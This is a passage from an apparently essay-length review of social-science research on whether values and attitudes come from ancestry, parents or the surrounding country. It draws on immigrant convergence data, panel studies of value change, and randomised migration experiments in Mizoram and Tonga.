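Here q is the chance that the next person she deals with belongs to her own minority. M is what she loses with the majority by keeping the minority's attitude, and m is what she loses with the minority by giving it up. Abandoning what her parents taught her brings a further loss, dτ, which rises with the effort they put into teaching it, and z is any other loss, which varies from child to child. If M and m are both 1 and she meets her own group 10% of the time, the left side is 0.8. In a neighbourhood where she meets them 40% of the time, it is 0.2. This fits the finding that women's work and fertility stayed closer to the patterns in their parents' country in groups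 that lived close together.

A person who distrusts everyone misses out on a lot of business and friendship, so M is large for trust. Disagreeing with the majority about abortion does little harm in everyday dealings, but parents may care a great deal about it. The model also fits views on women. The median distance from the norm shrank about four times as much for views on working mothers as for views on whether women are suited to politics. But belief in an afterlife converged quickly even though it brings no obvious advantage in dealing with others, which the researchers say puzzles them.

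### How far to trust the ranking

These percentages are less precise than they look. Each is based on only seven ethnic groups, so one group more or less changes it by 14 points.

Sampling error also makes groups appear to converge when they haven't. On the question about trust, the first generation had between 19 and 80 respondents per group, and the fourth between 62 and 536, so the first generation's distances contain roughly twice as much error. If ancestry had never affected an attitude, every measured distance would be pure error, and it would still appear to halve in about half of the groups. A figure of 43% or 57% is therefore hard to interpret on its own. But the error affects all the attitudes in much the same way, so their ranking is more reliable than the percentages, at least at the top and bottom.

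Even the order in which attitudes converge has changed with the data and methods. In an earlier draft, which covered only European immigrants, Giavazzi and colleagues put redistribution, premarital sex and children's independence among the attitudes that converged quickly. In the final version, all three are among the slower ones. In both versions, cooperation converges quickly and general political orientation doesn't.

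Differences between the ethnic groups are also suggestive at best. Americans of German descent converged on 79% of the attitudes and those of Polish descent on 38%. Convergence tended to be lower for groups from countries with stronger family ties (a correlation of −0.62) and for groups living in more segregated neighbourhoods (−0.56). Neither correlation is statistically significant, because with only seven groups the magnitude would have to reach about 0.75.

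Giavazzi and colleagues also asked how well the attitudes of people still living in the country of origin predicted those of Americans with ancestors from there. The link for trust weakened slowly, with coefficients of 0.39, 0.34, 0.26 and 0.22 over the four generations, so more than half of it remained after about a century. The link for churchgoing dropped from 0.31 to 0.10 in a single generation and was gone by the fourth. The link for valuing independence in children fell from 0.42 to 0.11 and then to nothing.

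On this test trust is the most persistent attitude, although it is among those that converged when measured by distance from the American average. Most groups moved close to that average, but Italian and Mexican Americans still trusted others considerably less in the fourth generation, and the remaining differences between groups resemble those between their countries of origin. Whether trust counts as contingent on ancestry therefore depends on which ancestries are compared. A typical American with German great-grandparents would trust people about as much if those great-grandparents had been Irish, but probably somewhat less if they had been Italian.

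### What ancestry leaves mixed together

Italian immigrants teach their daughter values, but they also pass on their genes and shape her family's income, her household and usually her neighbourhood. If her values as an adult resemble those of Italians, any of these could be responsible.

Park and colleagues gave everyday dilemmas to 115 ten- and eleven-year-olds and 70 of their mothers, in rural Korea, urban Korea and Los Angeles, to test whether they put the family or the individual first. At home, children and mothers leaned towards the individual if the mother had more education and towards the family if grandparents lived in the household. Once the researchers took these circumstances into account, Koreans were no more likely than European Americans to put the family first. The sample was small, but the finding suggests that some of what researchers attribute to Korean culture is the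 effect of family circumstances, such as living with grandparents.

Genes are a less likely explanation for most of these attitudes, because the link with the country of origin fades too fast. A child with one Italian parent has half of that parent's Italian ancestry, and a child with two has all of it. If genes alone connected immigrants' attitudes with the country of origin, the connection could at most halve in one generation. Giavazzi and colleagues could match nine attitudes with surveys from the countries of origin, and for five of them the connection weakened by more than half between the first generation and the second. Unlike their parents, the children had not lived in the country of origin. Genes could still contribute to what remains in the second generation, and the link for trust fades slowly enough that either teaching or genes could explain it.

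People adopted across borders could help to separate these influences. A girl born in Korea and adopted in infancy by a Swedish couple has Korean ancestry but a Swedish family, Swedish schools and Swedish neighbours. A daughter of Korean immigrants to Sweden also has Korean ancestry and attends Swedish schools, but her parents are Korean. If the immigrants' daughters differed from other Swedes by 0.30 standard deviations on some value, and the adopted girls by 0.05, then the 0.05 would be associated with ancestry and the other 0.25 would come from the family and its social circle.

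The 0.05 would include the effects of the months before adoption and of how strangers treat someone who looks foreign, neither of which is genetic. Some adoptive parents also deliberately teach a child about the country she came from. Adoptive couples tend to be better off than immigrants, so the 0.25 would reflect parents' circumstances as well as their teaching unless researchers matched the families on income and education.

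Some of the data already exist, because many of the adoptees in the Minnesota family study were born abroad. Comparing their average attitudes by country of birth would show whether, for instance, the Korean-born adoptees differ as a group from other Minnesotans. The Korean-born twin who grew up in the United States is a single case of this kind.

### Attitudes ranked by speed of convergence

The table ranks the eight groups of attitudes by how often the distance from the American norm had at least halved by the fourth generation, based on percentages from Giavazzi and colleagues. The last column gives the closest comparable result for first-generation immigrants in Europe, from Hammar for Sweden and from Gonnot for gay rights and redistribution. Attitudes to redistribution appear to converge quickly in Europe and slowly in America partly because the European figure is an average across immigrants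 from all countries, whose opposite leanings can cancel out, while the American figures are separate for each ancestry.

| Attitudes | Halved by second generation | Halved by fourth generation | First generation in Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation: whether others are trustworthy, fair and helpful | 33% | 81% | Trust: about half the gap left after ten years |
| Family: divorce, obedience, living with grown children | 43% | 67% | Importance of family: gap closed after about ten years |
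| Gender roles: working mothers, women in politics | 43% | 64% | – |
| Religion: churchgoing, prayer, strength of affiliation | 46% | 60% | Importance of religion: about half the gap left after ten years |
| Abortion | 50% | 57% | – |
| Whether people get ahead by work or by luck | 57% | 57% | – |
| Sexual behaviour: premarital and gay sex | 43% | 43% | Gay rights: no significant change before 20 years |
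| Government: redistribution, help for the poor, political orientation | 43% | 38% | Redistribution: average gap closed in 5 to 10 years |

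## Adults followed over time, including before and after a move

Researchers have to question the same people repeatedly to learn whether anyone's values changed, because a survey that compares new arrivals with long-settled immigrants can't show this. A few have done so with emigrants. Their results need to be compared with those of adults who never emigrate, whose values also change to some degree.

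### Rank and average

Researchers measure stability of rank by correlating people's scores at two times, and stability of the average by comparing the two means. If a flood left everyone in a town caring half a point more about security, the average would rise but people would keep their ranks. The order could also change without moving the average, if half the people rose by a point and half fell by a point.

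Measurement error lowers the correlation, because a woman whose values haven't changed will still tick slightly different boxes the second time. If the questionnaire is equally reliable on both occasions, dividing by the reliability corrects for this:

true correlation = observed correlation / reliability

An observed correlation of 0.65 with a reliability of 0.75 implies a true one of about 0.87.

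The correction can be too large, because reliability here means agreement among the items for one value. A woman may care a lot about obeying rules but little about whether she annoys people. That difference lowers the reliability of her conformity score, even though it may well last from one survey to the next.

Even with a true correlation of 0.87, the standard deviation of individual changes is about half that of the values themselves (√(2 × (1 − 0.87)) = 0.51).

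### People who mostly stayed put

Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues (2016), in *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood*, gave Schwartz's portraits to 270 young adults three times, four years apart. The correlations between successive scores, averaged across the ten values, were 0.69 over the first interval and 0.77 over the second.

Those figures are higher than the highest correlation between identical twins in the Australian study, which was 0.52, for tradition. A young adult seems to resemble herself four years ago more than she resembles her identical twin. This suggests that the non-shared environment isn't all measurement error and passing moods. If a correlation of 0.69 over time and one of 0.52 between twins applied to the same people and the same value, at least 17% of the variance would come from differences that persist for years and that neither genes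 nor a shared home can explain.

Average values changed too, with the young adults coming to care more about conservation, self-transcendence and power and less about achievement, while openness to change stayed level. The rise in both power and self-transcendence is odd, since they lie on opposite sides of Schwartz's circle. The changes in individuals fitted the circle better, correlating across the ten values in roughly the pattern it predicts.

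Milfont, Milojev and Sibley (2016), in *Values Stability and Change in Adulthood*, followed 3,962 New Zealanders aged 25 to 75 for three years. Their value priorities were highly stable, except that women's conservation values became less stable after 50. Older people cared more about self-transcendence and conservation, and younger people more about self-enhancement and openness to change. Milfont and colleagues suggest that values shift slowly as people mature. The rise in conservation among Vecchione's young adults supports this, but some of the age difference may be generational, because the 70-year-olds grew up in a different New Zealand from the 30-year-olds.

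### Settled dispositions or continual updating

Someone who reports a settled view carelessly can change her answers as often as someone who really changes her mind. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, found a way to tell the two apart with three rounds of questions.

They compare two models. In the settled dispositions model, each answer is a fixed personal tendency plus a temporary disturbance. In the active updating model, each answer is the previous answer plus whatever has changed since, and the change carries over into later answers. Suppose a woman scores 1 on a four-point question in 2006 and 3 in 2008. If her disposition is settled, both answers are equally good evidence of it, so the best prediction for 2010 is their average, 2. If she has updated, the best prediction is 3, and her first answer adds nothing. Kiley and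 Vaisey combined the two in one equation:

expected third answer = α + β × [φ × (second answer) + (1 − φ) × (first answer)]

Here α is a constant and β measures how consistently people answer. The test depends on φ, which is 0.5 if dispositions are settled and rises towards 1 if people update.

They applied this to 183 questions on attitudes and behaviour from the General Social Survey, using three panels of American adults who each answered three times over four years between 2006 and 2014. Answers to 75 questions showed no sign of updating. Most estimates of φ lay between 0.5 and 0.6, so temporary changes and errors greatly outnumbered lasting changes even on many questions where some people updated.

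Attitudes to race, gender, family and civil liberties were mostly settled. A few others, including political ideology and whether most people can be trusted, showed updating only up to the age of 30. Party identification, churchgoing and gun ownership changed more lastingly than ideology. Kiley and Vaisey point out that such changes have outside support. For example, someone who starts going to church makes friends there, which makes her more likely to keep going. Views on whether children should obey or think for themselves, which come close to one of Schwartz's values, also showed some updating, perhaps because people had children.

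Answers to all six questions on gay rights also showed updating. The immigrants in Western Europe, by contrast, showed no significant change in their views on gay rights before 20 years of residence. During the American panels, politicians of both parties were changing their positions and the issue was constantly in the news. How fast an attitude changes may depend as much on what is happening around people as on the kind of attitude.

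Kiley and Vaisey use a question on whether abortion should be legal after rape to illustrate how rare lasting change was. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first and second rounds. If all of them had settled views, about half (129) should have repeated their second answer in the third round. Instead, 147 did, and Kiley and Vaisey treat the extra 18 people, less than 1% of the sample, as evidence of lasting change.

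I think the correct count is about twice as high. People who had really changed their minds would all repeat their second answer, but the calculation assumes that half of them would have repeated it anyway. About 37 people must have changed lastingly to produce 147 repeats, with half of the other 220 repeating their answer by chance. Those 37 people are only 1.6% of the sample, but the figure covers just two years. If 1.6% of adults changed lastingly in every two-year period, and everyone was equally likely to do so each time, about 28% would change at least once in forty years.

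The method can also miss change. Measurement error pushes φ towards 0.5, and if everyone's opinion shifted by the same amount, the constant α would absorb the shift. Lersch (2023), in *Change in Personal Culture over the Life Course*, objects that the evidence for stability comes from short panels, while a growing number of studies using longer ones find changes after major life events. He proposes a model in which early experience has lasting effects but people can still change later. The two findings are compatible if most adults go through few such events in any four years.

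### Choosing a setting and being changed by it

Emigrating is a major change, but people usually choose it. *Value Stability and Change during Self-Chosen Life Transitions*, by Bardi, Buchanan and colleagues, distinguishes two reasons why people's values might fit a setting they have chosen: self-selection, where their values already fit and may be part of why they chose it, and socialisation, where the setting changes their values until they fit. The researchers compared newcomers with the general population or with people who had chosen something else to look for self-selection, and followed the newcomers over time to look for socialisation.

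Police recruits in England already valued conformity and power more, and self-direction less, than other Britons of their age in the second week of training, before they had worked with experienced officers. Nine months later, after making arrests and working in prisons, the 39 who answered again had not moved significantly further in that direction.

Psychology and business students showed the same pattern. At the start of their degrees, psychology students cared more than business students about benevolence and universalism and less about power, and the gap didn't widen over two years of study. Bardi and colleagues also surveyed school-leavers who were fairly sure which of the two subjects they would study. They showed the same differences 8 to 11 months before their courses began, so the first weeks at university can't have created them.

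Some students did change in line with their career plans. Psychology students who were considering a career in management by their third year had come to value power more, and those considering a money-making career had come to value benevolence less. Business students who were more confident about a money-making career also came to value power more. But the change in values may have come first and led to those career plans.

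### Before and after emigrating

Ingrian Finns are people of Finnish descent whose families lived in Russia for generations. In the University of Helsinki's *INPRES project*, researchers recruited them from the language courses they took in Russia before moving to Finland. Lönnqvist and colleagues measured the values of 145 of these migrants before and after the move, about 19 months apart. Universalism and security became more important to them, while power and achievement became less important.

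The rise in universalism and the fall in power and achievement fit Schwartz's circle. The rise in security is harder to explain as socialisation, because Finns don't give security an especially high priority. Lönnqvist and colleagues attribute it to the insecurity of being a migrant. Moving to a richer and safer country may therefore make security matter more at first, even if it makes security matter less in the long run. Two measurements can't show whether the values later moved back, and a change measured only in migrants could also reflect ageing or events that affected people who stayed in Russia too.

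The average changes are a poor guide to how any one migrant's values changed. The pattern of changes in one person's values shared only 2% of its variance with the pattern in another's, a correlation of about 0.14. Some of this mismatch is noise, because differences between two scores are much less reliable than the scores themselves. If the scores had a reliability of 0.75 and an observed correlation of 0.65 over time, only about 29% of the variation in people's changes would be real ((0.75 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65)). Still, the same move probably affected different people in different ways.

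Between 2007 and 2009, researchers recruited 418 Polish migrants within three months of their arrival in Britain, through Polish shops, churches, websites and coach stations. They questioned them then and twice more at nine-month intervals, but had no measurements from before the move. Bardi and colleagues analysed the 151 who completed all three rounds and were still in Britain, and compared them with European Social Survey respondents aged 20 to 40, 471 in Poland and 576 in Britain.

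On arrival, the migrants already differed from Poles at home in the British direction on six of the eight values where such a difference would suggest self-selection. They cared more about self-direction and stimulation, and less about power, security, conformity and tradition. Over the next year and a half, only self-direction and power changed significantly, and neither moved back during that time. The scores below measure each value's importance relative to the person's other values, so a negative score means the value matters less to that person than their values do on average.

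| Value | Poles in Poland | Migrants on arrival | Migrants 18 months later | Britons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.66 | 0.48 |
| Power | −0.67 | −1.39 | −1.08 | −0.93 |

The migrants were already about 70% of the way from the Polish average to the British one on self-direction when they arrived. Anyone who surveyed only long-settled migrants could easily have mistaken this difference for an effect of living in Britain. Bardi and colleagues can't rule out very rapid change in the first weeks, because they had no equivalent of the school-leavers for the migrants. The migrants may also have differed from other Poles in education or home town, which could explain both their values and their decision to leave.

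The later changes are also hard to attribute to socialisation. Self-direction rose past the British level, so the migrants were less like Britons in this respect after 18 months than when they arrived. Perhaps they overcompensated in trying to fit in, or perhaps they found more chances to live as they liked and came to value that more. Power rose towards the British level, but also towards the Polish level. People who have just arrived in a country with no job and few contacts may care less about status for a while, and the rise could be a return to normal.

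Bardi and colleagues' best evidence for socialisation is that the overall difference between the migrants and Britons across all ten values fell, on their measure, from 0.31 to 0.26 and then to 0.16. Because the study followed the same 151 people, return migration can't have produced this convergence. But only about half of the original sample answered the third round, and 40 of those who answered had gone back to Poland, so the result may not hold for migrants in general.

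The researchers conclude that values change when most of a person's life changes at once, because someone who changes only her job can still pursue her old values at home. This is plausible, but the comparison with the police is weak because, in a sample of 39, a change as consistent as the Poles' rise in self-direction would have reached significance only about a third of the time. The 131 psychology students are better evidence, since the study would probably have detected such a change among them.

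*The structure of intraindividual value change* (2009) further supports this idea, finding that people who had been through more life-changing events changed their values more, and that age made little difference once events were taken into account. Older adults' values may seem more stable partly because they experience fewer such events. Beliefs may also matter. *The Temporal Reciprocity of Values and Beliefs* (Goodwin, Polek and Bardi, 2012), which used the same Polish panel, found that some values predicted changes in how complex and unpredictable migrants believed other people to be, and that this belief predicted changes in some values. Migrants' values may therefore change differently in the same country depending on the beliefs they arrive with.

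### Why a stable value may still be contingent

A correlation over time measures how well differences between people last, but not where those differences came from. Suppose a coin toss at fifteen decided whether each person would value tradition, and no one changed afterwards. The correlation between values at twenty and at sixty would be 1, yet each person could just as easily have had the opposite value. Kiley and Vaisey's settled dispositions model is consistent with this, since it assumes only that people acquired their dispositions before the survey began.

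When a society's opinions change, stability in individual adults can be evidence that their values are contingent. Kiley and Vaisey note that in 1972 over 40% of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage. Three decades later so few did that the General Social Survey dropped the question. If adults rarely changed their minds about race in those decades, as was the case between 2006 and 2014, most of the decline must have come from younger people with different views replacing older people who died. Americans' genes can't have changed enough in thirty years to explain the difference, so many lifelong supporters of the ban would presumably have opposed it if they had been born a generation later.

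Stability may also depend on surroundings that people choose. A woman who values independence may look for work that allows it and friends who admire it, and both may help keep that value strong. Panel studies can't show what would happen to her values without that support, whether they follow people who stayed or people who emigrated by choice. Bardi and colleagues recommend studying changes that people did not choose. An emigration lottery comes close, because chance determines who goes and who stays.

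## A randomised trial of migration from India to the Gulf

Emigrants often differ from other people before they leave, as the Poles in Britain seem to have done. In *How Migrating Overseas Shapes Political Preferences*, Gaikwad, Hanson and Tóth (2025) describe a trial that avoided this problem by randomly choosing who got help moving abroad. They ran it in Mizoram, a remote state in north-east India. Most people there are Mizos, a largely Christian minority who often face discrimination elsewhere in the country.

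In 2018 the researchers advertised for people who wanted to work abroad but lacked the contacts. They accepted 392 applicants who spoke English and had finished at least Grade 10. The average applicant was 23, and more than 85% were unemployed. The researchers matched the applicants in pairs by age, sex, education and level of English, then picked one from each pair at random. The 196 they picked could take a free five-week course in hotel and restaurant work, followed by interviews with Gulf employers such as Pizza Hut and Mandarin Oriental. Anyone who got a job also got help with visas and medical certificates. The other 196 formed the comparison group.

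In early 2021, about two years after the job interviews began, the researchers reached 248 of the 392 people by phone or WhatsApp (63%). That leaves out many people, but response rates were similar in the offered group (66%) and the comparison group (61%), and respondents in both had similar backgrounds. Among respondents, 23% of the offered group had lived overseas, compared with 3% of the comparison group. But 32% of the comparison group had moved elsewhere in India, compared with 13% of the offered group. Most people who went to the Gulf because of the offer would probably otherwise have taken a job in a city like Delhi or Mumbai, so the trial provides little evidence about the effect of leaving home in itself.

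### Effects of the offer

*Bridging the Gulf* (Gaikwad, Hanson and Tóth 2022) reports the trial's results on attitudes to other peoples and to international cooperation, and *Bringing Autocracy Home?* (Gaikwad, Hanson and Tóth 2024) reports those on democracy and political activity. The table gives the effect on each overall index, with an example of a question included in it.

| Index | Effect of the offer (standard deviations) | Example question | Comparison group | Offered group |
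|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of other groups | +0.35 | A relative may marry a non-Mizo | 52% | 65% |
| Support for international cooperation | +0.23 | Trade improves people's lives (1–5) | 4.04 | 4.27 |
| Opposition to taxation and redistribution | +0.35 | It is "very possible" for the poor to get rich by hard work | 50% | 63% |
| Preference for democracy | −0.10 | Better a democracy that leaves problems unsolved than an authoritarian government that solves them | 50% | 37% |
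| Trust in Indian governments | +0.26 | The state government can solve problems (1–4) | 2.96 | 3.20 |
| Political activity other than voting | +0.29 | Tried to persuade others how to vote | 3% | 14% |

The results for acceptance of other groups and for redistribution are the most secure. The result for cooperation is weaker. The researchers tested it in one direction only, which makes significance easier to reach, and it narrowly missed the threshold once they corrected for testing several hypotheses (p = 0.038 against a limit of 0.03). Support for immigration, including immigration from neighbouring Bangladesh into Mizoram, didn't change significantly.

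The overall preference for democracy didn't change significantly either, although answers to one of the three questions used to measure it moved clearly towards authoritarian government. That question was about governments in general, while the other two were about India and Mizoram. Perhaps some people came to admire efficient autocracies without wanting one at home, or the result is due to chance.

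Turnout in India's 2019 national election was lower in the offered group (68% against 79%). Indians abroad generally have to travel home to vote, and the two groups didn't differ significantly in whether they intended to vote in future. So the lower turnout, like the local differences in standing for office in Sweden, needn't reflect a change in values.

### From the offer to the move

All these figures are effects of the offer, averaged over everyone who received it, and about three-quarters of those people never went abroad. The effect of migrating must be larger if only migrants changed. The offer raised the share who migrated from 3% to 23%, so it sent about one person in five abroad who would not otherwise have gone. If it changed nobody else's attitudes, that fifth accounts for the whole difference between the groups. For acceptance of other groups:

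effect of migrating = effect of the offer / difference in migration rates

= 0.354 / (0.23 − 0.03) ≈ 1.8 standard deviations

The same division gives about 1.2 for international cooperation (0.231 / 0.20).

An effect of 1.8 standard deviations would be larger than the average difference between two people picked at random, but the estimate is very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.4 to 3.2. In the World Bank's *A successful intervention to boost international migration*, the economist David McKenzie calculates that the offer produced only about 26 extra migrants among respondents, and he advises caution about the effects of migration itself.

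The division also assumes that the offer affected attitudes only by sending people abroad. This clearly fails for redistribution. The researchers ran an extra survey in early 2019, after choosing who would get the offer but before anyone had a job abroad, and the offered group was already 0.21 standard deviations more opposed to redistribution. Dividing the final difference of 0.35 by 0.20 would give an effect of 1.75 per migrant. But if the early shift was permanent and equally large in everyone with an offer, migration added only 0.14 to the average, or 0.7 per migrant.

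The assumption looks more reasonable for acceptance of other groups. Gaikwad and colleagues used people's characteristics at the start to predict who would migrate if given the chance. The offer raised acceptance by 0.87 standard deviations among the 68 likely migrants and by 0.16 among the other 180, which wasn't significant. It increased migration by 59 percentage points among the likely migrants, so the effect of migrating is about 1.5 standard deviations (0.87 / 0.59), not far from the first estimate. This check isn't perfect, because they trained the prediction model on members of the offered group who had left, and it may have identified migrants in that group better than their counterparts in the comparison group.

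Support for international cooperation rose almost as much among the unlikely migrants (0.21) as among the likely ones (0.25), though one would expect a larger gap if living abroad were responsible. The share of people who chose "citizen of the world" as their main identity rose from 14% to 23% overall, but by 13 percentage points among unlikely migrants and only 3 among likely ones. The groups are small, and these differences may be due to chance. Still, they make it hard to conclude that migration made people more cosmopolitan in general, rather than just warmer towards particular peoples.

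The training course is unlikely to explain much. Similar courses are common in Mizoram, and 43% of the comparison group took one, compared with 58% of the offered group. Within the comparison group, people who had taken a course scored 0.26 higher on acceptance of other groups, but this difference wasn't significant. Even if the course caused the whole difference, 15 percentage points more attendance would raise the offered group's average by only about 0.04 (0.15 × 0.26).

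### Contact with other peoples

The researchers attribute the rise in acceptance to contact. People in the offered group worked and ate with non-Indians more often, and nearly all the migrants spent most of their time with colleagues and neighbours from countries such as Nepal, the Philippines and Bangladesh. One woman had wondered whether it was safe to admit her religion in a Muslim country, but found that "no one is bothered that I'm a Christian". People who had moved within India showed no significant change in acceptance, although they presumably met plenty of non-Mizos too.

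The migrants' opinions of Middle Easterners improved more than their opinions of any other group in the index, even though they mostly met Middle Easterners as customers or employers. Migrant workers in the Gulf also depend on their employers for visas and have no route to citizenship. These conditions differ from the equal, cooperative contact that many scholars have argued is necessary to reduce prejudice.

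Extra money, as well as contact with foreigners, could make people more tolerant. To test this, the researchers surveyed one relative, usually a parent, of each of 303 applicants. Migrants sent home about half their wages, so their families became better off without meeting any foreigners. The families' overall acceptance of other groups didn't rise, which supports the contact explanation. However, relatives of people in the offered group did think better of Middle Easterners, by 0.17 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.21 for the applicants. The survey asked so many questions that one such result could be chance. But the relatives may also have thought better of Middle Easterners because they paid the migrants' wages, and the migrants' own views may have improved for the same reason.

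### Income and self-reliance

The family survey is also evidence against greater wealth as the reason support for redistribution fell. Average earnings in the offered group were more than double those in the comparison group, at about 10,400 rupees a month ($140) against 4,800 ($65). If greater wealth turned people against redistribution, the families should have become less supportive too, but 73% of relatives in the offered group strongly favoured government action to reduce income differences, compared with 61% in the comparison group.

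Gaikwad and colleagues conclude that how people get money matters. Migrants went somewhere unfamiliar and succeeded by their own efforts, so they came to think others could do the same, while their relatives came to depend more on someone else's wages. In interviews, migrants often said they had become more confident and no longer needed their parents' money. The offered group also expected to marry and have children almost two years later than the comparison group, which the researchers read as a sign of confidence in their careers.

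This comparison rules out household income as the sole cause, but it doesn't separate self-reliance from personal earnings, because a migrant earns her own wage and feels that she has earned it, while her mother does neither. The shift in early 2019 is better evidence, because nobody had earned anything in the Gulf yet. Some people had applied for passports and looked up foreign labour laws, so they may already have felt more self-reliant, but they could also have expected to be richer. McKenzie notes that in an earlier draft even people unlikely to migrate had changed their views, which suggests that having the option to leave was enough.

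### Life under another government

Migrants' trust in Indian governments rose, although Gaikwad and colleagues had predicted a fall. The rise is evidence against another possible explanation for migrants' changed views on taxes, which is that seeing Gulf governments use oil money to provide good services with very little tax made them think India wastes its revenue. One interviewee did praise the lack of tax in the Gulf.

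They now think that living under a monarchy made migrants appreciate India's democracy. The interviews partly support this. Several migrants admired the Gulf's roads, safety and handling of the pandemic but still wanted to choose their own leaders. One complained that after a ruler's death, "we were not even allowed to smile".

Gratitude is another possible explanation. The state government helped to run the programme, and people who had just been offered a way out of unemployment may well have viewed that government more favourably as a result. Confidence in the state government's ability to solve problems rose more than confidence in the national or local government, although the differences between the three weren't significant. If the researchers are right that the extra political activity took place mainly around the state election of December 2018, before anyone had left, then migration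 didn't cause most of it.

### The Tongan lottery

New Zealand has used a ballot to select some of the Tongans who apply to move there, which creates a similar experiment. In *The Long-Term Impact of International Migration on Economic Decision-Making*, Gibson, McKenzie and colleagues (2016) studied how moving affects people's economic preferences by comparing applicants who had won the ballot and moved with applicants who had lost. Both groups had wanted to go, so the comparison avoids self-selection in much the same way as the Mizoram trial.

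The move raised the migrants' incomes substantially, and Gibson, McKenzie and colleagues (2015) found that the gain was about as large almost a decade later as in the first year. Yet they found no significant effect on willingness to take risks, patience (how far people will wait for a larger reward) or belief in free markets. They see this as support for economic models that treat such preferences as fixed. The result contrasts with recent evidence that preferences change after bad experiences.

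The Tongan result on risk and patience doesn't conflict with anything from Mizoram, where the researchers measured neither. The result on free markets is harder to reconcile with the Mizos' turn against redistribution, though the questions differ, and someone can believe in markets and still want high taxes on the rich. New Zealand's substantial welfare state might also offset any effect of succeeding by one's own efforts. Perhaps the Mizos' change came from the excitement of a new opportunity and would have faded within ten years. A non-significant result for the Tongans also doesn't rule out a modest change.

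### Deeper values and the return home

Neither experiment used Schwartz's portraits or another measure of broad values. A change in universalism does not easily explain the two clearest changes in Mizoram. If the migrants had come to care more about everyone's welfare, they should have become more accepting of foreigners, which they did, but probably also more favourable to helping the poor, which they did not.

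They may instead have changed their beliefs about the world but not their values. A woman who finds that Pakistanis make good colleagues will like Pakistanis more. If she decides that hard work can make anyone rich, she may see less need for redistribution while caring about poor people as much as before. The question about hard work is itself about what is possible rather than what is desirable.

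A rise in self-direction could also explain both changes. Self-direction is next to universalism in Schwartz's circle, it fits the migrants' talk of independence, and it also rose among the Poles in Britain. The answers from Mizoram aren't enough to tell a change of this kind from a change in beliefs.

It is also unclear whether the new attitudes last after migrants return home. About half the Mizo migrants came back after a one-year contract, but only about 30 people in the offered group who answered the final survey had been abroad. Comparing 15 who had returned with 15 who were still away could detect only a very large difference. The Tongan study followed migrants for much longer, but they had settled in New Zealand.

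## What the studies show when taken together

Twin and adoption studies suggest that the home a person grew up in has little lasting effect on her broad values, while studies of migrants suggest that her country can matter a good deal. In the Australian and German twin samples, homes accounted for only 6 to 8% of the differences in Schwartz's values. Yet immigrants in Western Europe still differed from natives on gay rights after twenty years, and Americans' trust in other people was still related to where their great-grandparents came from. It would be odd if parents could not shape a child's values but the country where they raised her could.

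Twin and adoption studies compare homes inside one country, which explains most of their apparent conflict with migration studies. The laws and schools that nearly all those families share can affect only the average, and the twin formulas use only differences from the average.

Suppose tradition scores average 4.0 in one country and 3.0 in another, purely because of what it is like to grow up there. Suppose also that the standard deviation within each country is 1 and that homes account for 5% of the variance there. A home one standard deviation more traditional than average then raises a child's score by 0.22 (the square root of 0.05), while growing up in the more traditional country raises it by 1.0. A researcher who studied twins in only one of the countries would correctly report that the home hardly matters. If she pooled equal numbers of twins from both, the difference between the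 countries would add 0.25 to the variance, and C would rise from 5% to 24% ((0.05 + 0.25) / 1.25) without any change in how parents raised their children.

### Where the small effect of parents stops

Steven Byrnes's essay *Heritability* states the usual lesson of twin and adoption studies as a rule of thumb: what parents do has little or no effect on what their child will be like as an adult. Byrnes thinks the rule is often right and that people who find it hard to believe misunderstand how children grow up, but he also describes where it stops applying.

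The rule covers only reasonably common ways of bringing up a child in one class and country. Something that happens to nearly every child in a population, or to almost none, could have a large effect and still add almost nothing to C. Byrnes's examples include severe poverty and neglect, new technologies, new cultural trends, and parents with a very rare skill. The psychotherapist David Burns, for instance, claims he can often cure depression in a single two-hour session, and Byrnes finds it plausible that a child raised by Burns would be less prone to depression as an adult. Twin studies can't test this, or the effect of a parent who is unusually good at teaching kindness, because hardly any parents have these skills.

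Byrnes thinks upbringing matters for some outcomes even among ordinary homes, because it sets a default. Americans tend to pick a party in childhood and often never change it. Each party can include people with very different outlooks, so genes can have more to do with a person's ideology than with her party. Religious affiliation and regional accents work in much the same way. Byrnes suspects that accents, and perhaps party, come more from friends and the local culture than from parents, who influence them mainly by choosing where to live. A twin study would count either influence as part of the shared environment.

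Upbringing can also show a child an option that she would not otherwise discover. Byrnes's example is Churubusco, a small town in Indiana. The average American has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of living there as an adult, but the chance is much higher for someone who grew up there. She knows that the town exists and what life there is like, even if her parents did nothing to make her want to live there. By contrast, everyone finds out about dishonesty and vanity without help, and has had plenty of time to try them by adulthood.

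Applied to values, this suggests that broad goals depend less on upbringing than particular ideals do. Anyone can discover that she likes safety or status, but someone who has never met a pacifist Quaker is much less likely to become one. The small effects of the home on Schwartz's ten values fit this prediction, but it is largely untested because standard questionnaires don't ask about rare ideals.

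Byrnes uses the same idea to explain a survey of thousands of people in his own online community. Among those with exactly one sibling, 72% were the elder, although birth order has little or no effect on personality. His after-the-fact guess is that younger children copy their elder siblings' more ordinary interests, which leaves them less time to find unusual ones. If he is right, the options a child comes across can matter even where C is zero, because differences between siblings count towards E.

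He also explains why a country might shape people's values even when their parents don't. In his view, children choose whom to copy, and as they grow up they increasingly choose older children, friends and celebrities over their parents. Apart from their parents, most of the people they might copy come from the country they live in. Copying people other than parents also allows norms to change quickly. Most American women, for example, stopped breastfeeding within a single generation in the mid-twentieth century.

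That would explain why the children of immigrants to Western Europe have values so close to those of natives. It doesn't explain as well why opinions on redistribution among immigrants' children still varied with their parents' country of origin, or why the Minnesota adoptees' parents still influenced their political and religious attitudes after thirty. Parents seem to influence opinions and affiliations more than broad priorities.

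### How much countries differ

So country may have a large effect on values, but the size varies. Smith and Bond (2019) report in *Cultures and Persons* that, in analyses of Schwartz's data, differences between countries make up 6 to 26% of the variance, depending on the value. For comparison, *Personality traits across countries* puts the average share for personality traits at 1.8%.

Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, reached a similar conclusion from three sets of data, the largest covering 84,887 people in 62 countries. They found more agreement than disagreement between countries about which values matter most, and argue that this refutes strong claims that culture determines values. Only conformity looked like a good measure of culture, in the sense of something a society's members share. They also ruled out two possible sources of error in the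 questionnaires, that people in different countries use the answer scale differently and that people rate themselves against their compatriots.

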